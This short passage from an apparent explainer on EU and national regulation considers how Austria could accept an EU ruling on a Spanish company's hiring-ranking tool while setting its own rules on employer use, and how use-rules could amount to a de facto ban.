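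Austria could use the same approach in the recruitment dispute. It could accept an EU decision on whether the tool works as its maker claims, and then pass a law on how Austrian employers may use rankings, for instance by requiring them to read every application. The Spanish company could keep selling its tool in Austria. National laws on use would need to be checked, since a country could effectively ban a tool by forbidding every practical use of it.
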